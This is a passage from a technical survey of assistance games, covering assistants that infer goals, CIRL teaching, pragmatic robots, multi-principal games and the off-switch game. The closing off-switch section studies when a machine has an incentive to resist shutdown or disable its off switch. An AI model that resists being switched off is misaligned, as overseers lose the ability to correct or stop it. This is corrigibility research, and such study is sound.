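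| All 226 folders | 1.32 clicks | 1.23 clicks |

The full model (bottom right) needed 10 per cent fewer clicks than the old program (top left). The Windows default had needed 2.6 clicks, so the old program had already removed nearly half. The new test also used a simulated person, who took every shortcut that brought the destination closer. Real people might overlook a shortcut or hesitate over it.

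### Help that is easy to refuse

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) identifies a class of problems in which a short-sighted assistant is provably close to the best possible. In these problems, called helper-action MDPs, each action the person could take has a matching helper action, such as opening the door they are about to walk through. If the help suits their goal, they accept it and gain one point; otherwise they carry on as they would have alone and lose nothing.

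Under the short-sighted rule, the assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still consistent with what the person has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their starting probabilities. Every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited half the probability or more, the refusal rules out all the goals it suited. If it suited less than half, so did the action the person took instead, and only the goals suited by that second action can remain.

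Each wrong offer at least halves the probability left on the remaining folders. An assistant that starts with 226 equally likely folders therefore makes at most seven wrong offers, because an eighth would leave less probability than a single folder has. If the person's folder has a starting probability of 1/8, the limit is three. On average, the number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In some tasks, no assistant can do much better. Fern and Tadepalli describe one with a fork at every step and equal chances on each side, where any assistant guesses wrong half the time. With 256 goals, that means four wrong offers on average, while the short-sighted rule never makes more than eight. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, but that policy would improve little on the short-sighted rule.

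These guarantees assume that bad offers don't burden the user. If so, a guess is always at least as good as silence, and the assistant doesn't have to decide, as LookOut did, whether to offer help at all. The assumption is nearly true of the tags that faded beside a writer's text, but not of a pop-up window. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) drops it. Its model of how people respond includes the effort of evaluating a proposal, and the assistant accounts for that effort when choosing what to propose.

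### Acting as if the goal will soon be known

In the invoice example, the assistant helps once and the person finishes alone, so it is easy to count the remaining clicks. Fern and colleagues made the same simplification in their folder test. If the assistant can keep helping, the value of a step depends on what it will have learned by the next one, which is what makes a POMDP hard. A common shortcut, called QMDP or hindsight optimisation, is to assume that the assistant will know the goal as soon as the current step is over:

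$$Q(b,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

$b(g)$ is the assistant's belief in goal $g$, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of first taking action $a$, then giving the best possible help to a person whose goal is known to be $g$. The assistant only has to solve one ordinary MDP for each goal and average the results.

QMDP averages each step's value over the possible goals, so steps that are useful for several goals score well. It gives no value to information, because it assumes the assistant will know the goal after the current step. Let $b(g)$ be the probability the assistant assigns to goal $g$, and $V_g$ the value of helping from now on if the goal is known to be $g$. If asking a question reduces the reward by $c$, it scores $\sum_g b(g)V_g - c$, while doing nothing scores $\sum_g b(g)V_g$. Asking therefore always scores lower than doing nothing, however uncertain the assistant is.

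*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows both effects. A robot has to bake a pie for somebody who is at work and can't answer questions. It doesn't know which filling they want, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust first and asks about the filling when they come home. QMDP would also start with the crust, but it runs into trouble afterwards. Suppose the person is equally likely to want apple, blueberry or cherry. The robot gets 10 points for the right pie and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 1 point for asking a question and 0.1 for waiting a turn. The person is now at home, reading, and giving no hint about the filling.

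| Next step | QMDP score | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the pie with apple | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Ask which filling | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Wait a turn | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The actual value of waiting is 8.9, because the best the robot can do afterwards is ask. QMDP estimates the value at 9.9, so the robot waits. The numbers are the same on the next turn and every turn after, so the robot keeps waiting and the crust never gets a filling.

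A robot that planned for its own uncertainty would ask, but only when the answer could change its actions enough to matter. If it already gave apple a probability of 0.95, going ahead would be worth 9.5 and asking would bring no net gain. In another version of the example, the robot may find worms in the apples and doesn't know whether the person would want worms in the compost. It can wait to ask until it finds one. A robot that had to learn the whole reward function before acting would ask about the compost even if there were no worms, and wouldn't start on the crust until the person came home.

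### How much short-sightedness costs

Fern and colleagues tested their short-sighted rules on 12 computer science students in two simple games. In the first, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch a resource such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to enter each square. The assistant could open one door before each move. It cut the number of actions to 51 or 55 per cent below the minimum the student would have needed alone, depending on the version of the rule. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

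In the second game, students cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. Students couldn't ignore what the assistant had done, so this was not a helper-action problem. Fern and colleagues didn't let the assistant pour anything into the bowl, because nobody could reverse that. A version of QMDP saved 54 per cent of the actions, while a rule based on the assumption that the assistant would help once and then leave the student to finish alone saved 64 per cent. The QMDP version tended to wait until the dish was nearly certain, while the other rule acted sooner. This looks like a mild form of the problem with the pie, in which waiting seems to do little harm if the goal is always about to become clear.

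With simulated players, searching three steps ahead raised the saving in the door game from 54 to 62 per cent, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the cooking game, it made no significant difference. The simulated players followed exactly the policy that the assistant used for planning, so the test, if anything, favoured looking ahead. In both games, the players' own moves revealed most of what the assistant needed to know, and the assistant could not ask them questions.

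### Sharing control of a robot arm

The same is true of a person steering a robot arm with a joystick, because every push is evidence of where they want the hand to go. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied QMDP to this problem. Earlier systems usually predicted the most likely target and helped more as the prediction became more certain. With QMDP, the arm can help before any target stands out as the most likely. If two objects lie ahead of the hand, the arm moves forward even when they are equally likely targets. If one lies to the left and the other to the right, no movement is good for both, so the arm leaves the choice to the person.

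The arm must not treat its own movements as evidence, though. If it moved towards a cup and then counted that movement as a sign that the person wanted the cup, it would become more confident in its first guess without any new evidence from the person. Javdani and colleagues therefore updated the arm's belief about the goal using only the person's joystick input.

Ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, with help from QMDP and a predict-then-help method in turn. They were significantly faster with QMDP and moved the joysticks less. Yet they leaned towards predict-then-help, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-help) to 7 (prefer QMDP), although with so few people the difference from neutral was not significant. One participant got faster with practice but still didn't like "feeling it has a mind of it's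 own". Those who preferred QMDP let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object, while those who preferred predict-then-help often pushed against the help.

This is a problem with the reward rather than with QMDP. The cost function already penalised the arm for departing from the person's command, but apparently not enough for some people, and a single penalty could not have suited everyone. A longer paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), notes that the method performs poorly where the robot has to gather information deliberately.

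### Fetching plates and unlocking doors

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper for simulated homes in which a person might be setting a table, loading a dishwasher or stocking a fridge, with 661 possible goals. A neural network proposes 20 goals at a time, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. The helper discards any goal whose prediction doesn't match what the person does. When it runs out of goals, or its predictions reach their time limit, it draws 20 more.

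The helper then looks for a subgoal $e$, such as "a plate on the kitchen table", that is worth achieving on the person's behalf:

$$V(e) = w_r\,p(e)\max(L_M(e)-L_H(e),\,0) - w_c\,L_H(e) - w_m\,\Delta(e)$$

The probability $p(e)$ is the share of the remaining guesses in which the subgoal appears, either as part of the goal or as a step toward it. $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps that the person and the helper would need to complete the subgoal, and $\Delta$ is how much further it would take the home from its original state. The $w$ terms are fixed weights. If fetching a plate would take the person 20 steps and the helper 5, then with the first two weights at 1 and ignoring the third term, it is worthwhile for the helper to fetch the plate when the probability that the person needs it is above 1/3.

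Because the helper counts steps on the way to a goal, it can be useful before it knows which goal the person has. If the person has picked up two forks but could be heading for either of two tables, the helper hands over two plates, which the person will need to be holding in either case. The last term makes the helper tidy up. If it is carrying a fork and then infers that the table has enough, putting the fork back makes $\Delta$ negative and so raises the value. Without this term, the helper made 11 per cent more unnecessary changes to the home, though it was only marginally slower.

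NOPA sped up tasks more than every alternative except a helper that was given the goal. It beat a helper that planned for only the most likely goal, and its lead was larger when the neural network had little training data and guessed less accurately. A helper that ignored the person's actions and picked the subgoal most common among random goals gave little benefit, so choosing steps that would suit any goal was not enough. The methods ranked in the same order when ten human players took the person's role.

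People also say what they want, though not always clearly. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their words and their actions. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and itself, then uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say what the person said. Like the robot arm, it excludes its own actions from the evidence. If it included them, then after standing still it might infer that the person had a goal that required no help.

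CLIPS then chooses its action by QMDP. In one puzzle, a player collecting gems asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Only one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one. An assistant that drew one goal at random from its belief and pursued only that goal would sometimes open the other door.

Across 30 such puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, while human judges who saw the same evidence gave it 0.67. Assistants that used only the words, used only the actions or took the instruction literally needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. Each puzzle had only four possible goals, and CLIPS checked every one, which would not work with a much larger number. Tan and colleagues also point out that an assistant using QMDP will not ask a question, though a confused person would.

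### Planning to learn

Several later assistants do plan for what they might learn. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes one that gives advice, in the form "have you considered doing this?", and leaves the person to act. It is uncertain about the person's reward function and about biases that might make them reject good advice. To choose its advice, it repeatedly samples a possible reward function and set of biases from its belief, then simulates how a person with them would respond over several steps. When different kinds of people would respond differently to a piece of advice, the response helps the assistant choose better advice later, and the search includes this benefit when it evaluates the options.

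In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, people earned more reward with this assistant than with machines that first learned the reward function and then took over. Letting the assistant also act directly improved the results further, but then the person could no longer veto a bad decision. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* also describes a way of planning that accounts for what a person's response to a proposal would reveal.

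Other recent work questions the fixed human model. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant keeps a belief about the person's memory and its limits, and chooses which past observation to remind them of. This makes planning much harder, because the hidden part of the state changes at every step and can keep growing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't assume a fixed human policy. They study a repeated game in which both players learn. The assistant sees its reward in each round but not the preference behind it, so it can't work out what reward a different action would have earned.

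## Paperclips or staples: a person who teaches the machine

Someone clicking through folders unintentionally shows an assistant where they are going. If they know the assistant is watching, they can also choose an action to teach it something, even when another action would get slightly more done. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original form of the assistance game, includes this choice because the person considers the assistant's belief when planning.

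### The game and its size

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game between a person $H$ and a robot $R$ as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world, which both players can see
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the person and the robot
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
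- $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive if the goal is $\theta$
- $P_0$ gives the starting probabilities of states and goals, which both players know
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a randomly drawn state and goal, and only the person sees the goal. At every step, both players see the state, each choose an action, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The definition includes no bonus for teaching or learning, so the players do either only when it raises their shared reward.

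Problems in which two cooperating players each have private information are extremely hard in general, and the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the goal is the only private information. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of world state and goal. In the general case, the hidden state would also include everything each player had observed. Because CIRL's hidden state leaves out these observations, the robot can discard its history and keep only its current belief.

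The coordinator still has many rules to choose from, because a rule names one action for every goal. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player has three actions (prepare one, prepare the other or do nothing). With six recipes, there are $3^6 = 729$ rules for the person, which makes 2,187 combinations with the robot's three actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids searching through the person's rules. For any robot plan, a person who knows the goal can work out their own best action, so the algorithm can fill in that action and search only the robot's three. With three recipes, this cut the solution time from 394.5 seconds to 0.11, and with four the older method ran out of memory. The new method also works for a person who makes mistakes, as long as their choices depend on how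 valuable each action is.

The best pair of policies is a benchmark for what the two players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the person learned the goal. Real people and robots rarely have that chance, so the benchmark is not a prediction of how they will act.

### Two items now, ninety later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, which ends the game.

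Since the robot has nothing left to learn, it can act on its average estimate of $\theta$, written $m$. Ninety paperclips are worth $90m$ on average, 90 staples are worth $90(1-m)$, and 50 of each are worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. The mixture is therefore best when $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

A person who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item they prefer. If the robot expects this and sees two paperclips, it infers that $\theta$ is above 1/2. Its average estimate of $\theta$ becomes 3/4, and it makes 90 paperclips. If the person made one of each, the robot would infer that $\theta$ is exactly 1/2 and make 50 of each.

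Now suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more.

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For any $\theta$ above 1/2, making two paperclips earns a total of $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$, while making one of each earns 51. One of each is therefore better when $\theta$ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The same calculation for staples gives $92(1-\theta) < 51$, so $\theta$ must be above 41/92, or about 0.446. A person who teaches makes one of each when $\theta$ is between these two values.

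The same three replies are still best for the robot, because one of each now indicates a range of values centred on 1/2, and two paperclips indicate an average value of about 0.78.

Without teaching, the average total is $92 \times 3/4 = 69$. Teaching adds nothing at the two cut-offs and 5 at $\theta = 1/2$, which averages 2.5 over the range between the cut-offs. That range is 10/92 wide, so the new average is $69 + 25/92$, or about 69.27. The improvement is small, but even a robot that knew $\theta$ exactly would only raise the average to 69.28, so teaching achieves about 98 per cent of the possible gain.

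The person can also teach too much. If they made one of each whenever $\theta$ fell in the middle third of its range, the average would drop to 68.1, because the robot would make 50 of each even for people with a fairly clear preference.

The example proves that an expert's demonstration is not always the best lesson, even for a robot that expects to watch an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in a larger simulation, in which a person steered a robot around a map with several rewarding areas. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. The teacher also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better after the teacher's demonstration than after the expert's. They learned most when they assumed that the person was only moderately reliable. If a robot expects perfect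 behaviour, many different goals predict the same path, so the teacher cannot use that path to show which goal is right.

### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

Researchers call a person *pedagogic* if they choose actions partly for what the robot will infer. A *pragmatic* robot interprets the person's actions on the assumption that the person is pedagogic, while a *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. For example, a listener who hears that some of the students passed usually concludes that some failed, because a helpful speaker would otherwise have said "all".

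Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* in which doing nothing is informative. A person wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup and finishes the right meal. A literal robot, given the same actions, fails to work out what the person wants and doesn't finish the soup.

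With four recipes, the share of meals that came out right depended heavily on β, the person's reliability.

| Person's reliability | Person ignores the robot's learning, robot literal | Person pedagogic, robot pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

These people were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model of a person predicted. The right-hand column therefore shows what a pair can achieve once they share a convention, but the theory doesn't determine which one. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who has a blue and a red button and wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. The person can press the blue button to ask for the blue object, but using it to ask for the red one also works if the robot interprets it that way. People tend to match the colours, although the theory gives no reason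 to prefer that convention.

In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell studied a robot guided by the choices of a person who is still learning which of several options is best. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the person treats their choices purely as a code, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes those choices using a different convention.

### Four levels of reasoning about a block

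Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a convention by starting from a person who isn't teaching. In their block-building game, the person and the robot each have one block left to place. The shape the person wants needs both blocks at the side, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top. A correctly placed block earns 1 point and a misplaced one loses 1.

If a literal robot initially assigns probability $b = 0.25$ to the person's shape, a side block can raise that probability only to $2b/(1+b) = 0.4$, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Starting with the top also fails, because the robot then takes the side.

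This limit on belief, the *inference ceiling*, appears whenever the best actions for one goal are also good for another. With two goals, if $k$ actions are equally good for the true goal and $m$ for the other, and the first set lies inside the second, the ceiling is

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

A more reliable person can't raise this ceiling. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, attributes it to the assumption that the person acts in isolation while the robot only watches.

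The robot can get past the ceiling by reasoning through four levels:

1. A person working as if alone would place a block at the side for the first shape, and at the side or on top with equal probability for the second.
2. A literal robot would interpret the person's move on that basis and usually, but not always, choose its best reply.
3. A pedagogic person would predict this robot's replies and choose their move accordingly.
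4. A pragmatic robot interprets the real person's move as coming from the pedagogic person.

The third level separates the two shapes. After a side block, an imagined literal robot with β = 1 has a belief of 0.4 in the first shape, so it puts its own block at the side 40 per cent of the time. After a top block, it is certain of the second shape and replies correctly 88 per cent of the time.

| The person's move | Value if they want the first shape | Value if they want the second shape |
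|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A pedagogic person who wants the second shape now has a reason to place the block on top, because the literal robot is less likely to misunderstand it there. A block on the side therefore clearly signals the first shape. Assuming the person never makes mistakes, a pragmatic robot that sees a side block raises its belief in the first shape from 0.25 to 1 and completes the correct shape.

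The argument works only if the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best reply, the two opening moves would have equal value for either shape and the signal would disappear. The result also depends on how reliable the real person is. With the other figures unchanged, the pragmatic robot's belief would reach about 0.86 for a person with β = 5, but only about 0.40 for a person with β = 1, which is no higher than the literal robot's belief can go.

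Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning yields the best possible pair of policies under two conditions. First, no action can be the pedagogic person's best choice for two goals. Second, after the person signals the goal, the pair must still be able to achieve as much as if the robot had known it from the start. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, which is far less computation than planning in a POMDP.

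The office-supplies game meets neither condition. There are infinitely many values of $\theta$ and only three actions, so each action must represent a range of goals. Making one of each also gives the person less immediate reward than another action would, unless $\theta$ is 1/2. Extending the method to actions that only narrow down the goal remains an open problem.

### People who aren't teaching

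A pragmatic robot can go wrong when the person isn't teaching. Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and thinks there is an even chance that it may also walk on the grass. It sees somebody take the pavement. People who are free to use either might choose the pavement half the time, so a literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so it lowers the probability to zero.

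Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let $U$ be the shared payoff, $H_L$ and $H_P$ the literal and pedagogic person, and $R_L$ and $R_P$ the literal and pragmatic robot. In any game with a shared payoff,

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because the pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person.

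In the block game, with a starting belief of 0.25 and players who make no mistakes, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The pragmatic robot takes every side block as a request for the first shape. Half of the literal people who want the second shape start with a side block, so they get the wrong shape. With these numbers, a pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. In the office-supplies game, the choice of robot makes no difference because both give the same replies.

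To see how real people behave, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants only tried to score points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and that they would receive a bonus based on that person's score. Many in this second group walked over several safe colours or looped back across them to show that they were safe.

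Literal and pragmatic robots then guessed the reward function from these routes. The literal robot was at least as accurate as the pragmatic one for both groups, although the difference was not significant for the people who were trying to teach. This is surprising because the pragmatic robot's model of humans had been fitted to teaching behaviour and predicted the teachers' routes better than the literal robot's model did.

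Part of the explanation is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people who were asked to teach. In simulations, that much variation cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to about 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in those simulations, so real people must also have departed from the model in some unidentified way. Giving the robot a mixed model, which fitted the routes much better, made no difference. A model can fit well by predicting behaviour that is common under every goal, but the robot has to infer the goal from behaviour that differs between goals.

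Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its human model is accurate, and so gives them more control. The block game supports this, because everybody has a move that leads to the shape they want with a pragmatic robot, while people who want the first shape have no such move with a literal robot, however well they understand it. In this sense, the pragmatic robot is *corrigible*, or open to correction, though that doesn't mean it would let somebody switch it off.

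Both sides seem to be right about different things. Milli and Dragan measured how accurately a robot interprets people who can't see its reaction, while the reply is about what people could achieve if they knew which move to make. The 60 participants never watched a robot misunderstand them, so we can't tell from their routes whether they would have adapted. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with people and found some signs that people teach when they work with a robot, but they call it very preliminary. The literal assumption looks safer for a robot that gets one demonstration from a stranger, but the case for a pragmatic robot is much stronger when it works with the same person every day.

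### Learning a convention over many rounds

Players who meet repeatedly can also find a convention by trial and error. In the repeated game studied by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person acts first in each of $T$ rounds and the assistant replies. If $\theta^{(t)}$ is the person's preference in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward both players receive, their *assistance regret* is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

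The first term is a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, and the second is what the players actually earned. The paper's guarantee of about 63 per cent corresponds to $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$. At that value, the regret grows more slowly than $T$, so any average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies, which would take far too long to check. Instead, we can treat the assistant's policy as a menu. It fixes one reply to each of the person's actions, and the person chooses the action and reply that best suit their current preference.

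Menus have diminishing returns. In the office-supplies game, if the only item is "two paperclips, then 90 paperclips", the average total is 46. Adding "one of each, then 50 of each" raises the average by 14.1. If the menu already includes "two staples, then 90 staples", the same addition raises the average by only 0.27. Mathematicians call functions with this property *submodular* and have efficient methods for maximising them approximately. The algorithm solves a smoothed version of the problem and rounds the answer to a definite menu, the step that can lose up to 37 per cent of the value.

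Efficient algorithms can't guarantee more than this unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists consider that very unlikely. The limit applies to the hardest cases, and many games, including the paperclip game, are easy to solve exactly.

Since the players learn separately, they also have to stay coordinated. The person's algorithm works out a joint plan and rarely changes it, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the plan does change. The regret then grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing the person's new plans, the regret grows only as about $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

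The guarantee assumes that the person's preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. It also requires the person to follow their half of the algorithm, which involves repeatedly solving a large optimisation problem. Real users won't do that, so the result applies more to learning between two cooperating programs than between a person and a program.

### Several people with different preferences

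All of these results rely on the person and the machine wanting the same thing. Help for one user can harm bystanders, and even when a machine serves everyone involved, each person may want it to favour them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a "bandit apprentice" game, named after the slot machines (one-armed bandits) that mathematicians use to model repeated choices. Several people take turns choosing among a set of options. The robot sees what they choose but not how much they value it, and then tries to choose whatever gives the group the highest total value.

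Even honest people can leave the robot badly informed. Suppose one person values paperclips at 0.51 and tape at 0.49, and another values staples at 0.51 and tape at 0.49. Each always makes their favourite, so the robot sees them make only paperclips and staples. Tape would give the group 0.98, nearly twice as much as either. A robot that watches one perfectly rational person and then commits to an option loses nothing, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several such people its losses can grow in proportion to the length of the game.

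People may also mislead the robot on purpose. Suppose it counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and settles ties at random. One person votes for paperclips and another for staples. A third, Chris, values tape at 0.5, staples at 0.45 and paperclips at 0.05. If Chris makes tape, the vote is a three-way tie, and the robot's choice is worth 1/3 to Chris on average. If Chris makes staples, staples win the vote, and the robot's choice is worth 0.45 to Chris. Chris therefore loses 0.05 by making staples instead of tape, but gains about 0.12 from the robot's choice.

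Chris loses more by lying when demonstrations are longer. If everybody gives five demonstrations, Chris has to make staples at least three times to seem to prefer them. That loses Chris 0.15, which is more than the lie would gain. Chris would still lie in an ordinary ballot, where casting a false vote loses nothing in itself. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with three voters and three options, one demonstration from each voter removes the incentive to lie in one ninth of all possible sets of preferences and never creates such an incentive.

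This protection disappears when the robot's later actions matter much more than the demonstrations. In that case, suppose the robot follows a deterministic rule and each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard then implies that either one person decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to people who misrepresent their preferences. In a simulation, a robot learned from the routes that two people took. The second person did best by being honest when the first person's preferences were similar to their own, but did better by taking a misleading route when the first person wanted something the second had no interest in.

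Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before. This encourages people to choose options in order of preference, so the robot learns their whole ranking instead of just their favourite. It would learn that both paperclip and staple enthusiasts rank tape second, but not that they value it almost as much as their favourite. With $M$ options, the best possible total value exceeds what the robot achieves by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{M \log M}$ in the worst case.

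## The off-switch game: uncertainty as a reason to let people decide

An assistant that understands a person's behaviour still has to decide whether to let them overrule it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, does better if nobody can reach its off switch because, as Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the machine is trying to achieve a person's goal but is unsure what it is.

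### Act, switch off or wait

The assistant is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel for someone. The action has a value $U$ to that person, which may be negative. The person knows $U$, and the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can do one of three things:

- act without giving the person a chance to intervene, which is worth $U$
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
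- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it (worth $U$) or switches the assistant off (worth 0)

Disabling the off switch counts as acting. A rational person allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting is worth whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between the average value of waiting and the value of the better alternative:

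$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

This can't be negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. To see how large Δ is, let $G$ be the expected gain, $E[\max(U,0)]$, and $L$ the expected loss, $E[\max(-U,0)]$. Acting is worth $G-L$ and waiting is worth $G$, so

$$\Delta = G - \max(G-L,\,0) = \min(G,L)$$

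Waiting avoids the expected loss from acting and keeps the expected gain that switching off would give up. Δ is therefore positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Then $G$ is 6 and $L$ is 4. Acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so Δ is 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. In the off-switch game, the assistant learns from the person's response whether $U$ is positive or negative.

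However, the person's response has to depend on $U$. If the person allowed actions at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half as much as acting, 1 instead of 2. The assistant would do better to act, and it would have good reason to protect itself from random presses of the switch.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes approve bad actions and reject good ones. If they do either with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$. When acting is better than switching off, waiting is better still only if

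$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the right-hand side is the assistant's probability of being wrong. The assistant should then let the person decide only if the person is less likely than the assistant to make a mistake.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Wait, no mistakes | Δ | Wait, 5% mistakes | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
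| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 1% |

If the robot is 95 per cent sure that its action is good, it has no incentive to wait for a person who decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time. This is sometimes the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

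The error rate also depends on the stakes. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.3 gets a choice between +10 and 0 wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and a choice between +1 and 0 about 43 per cent of the time. For such a person, and a belief about $U$ that follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

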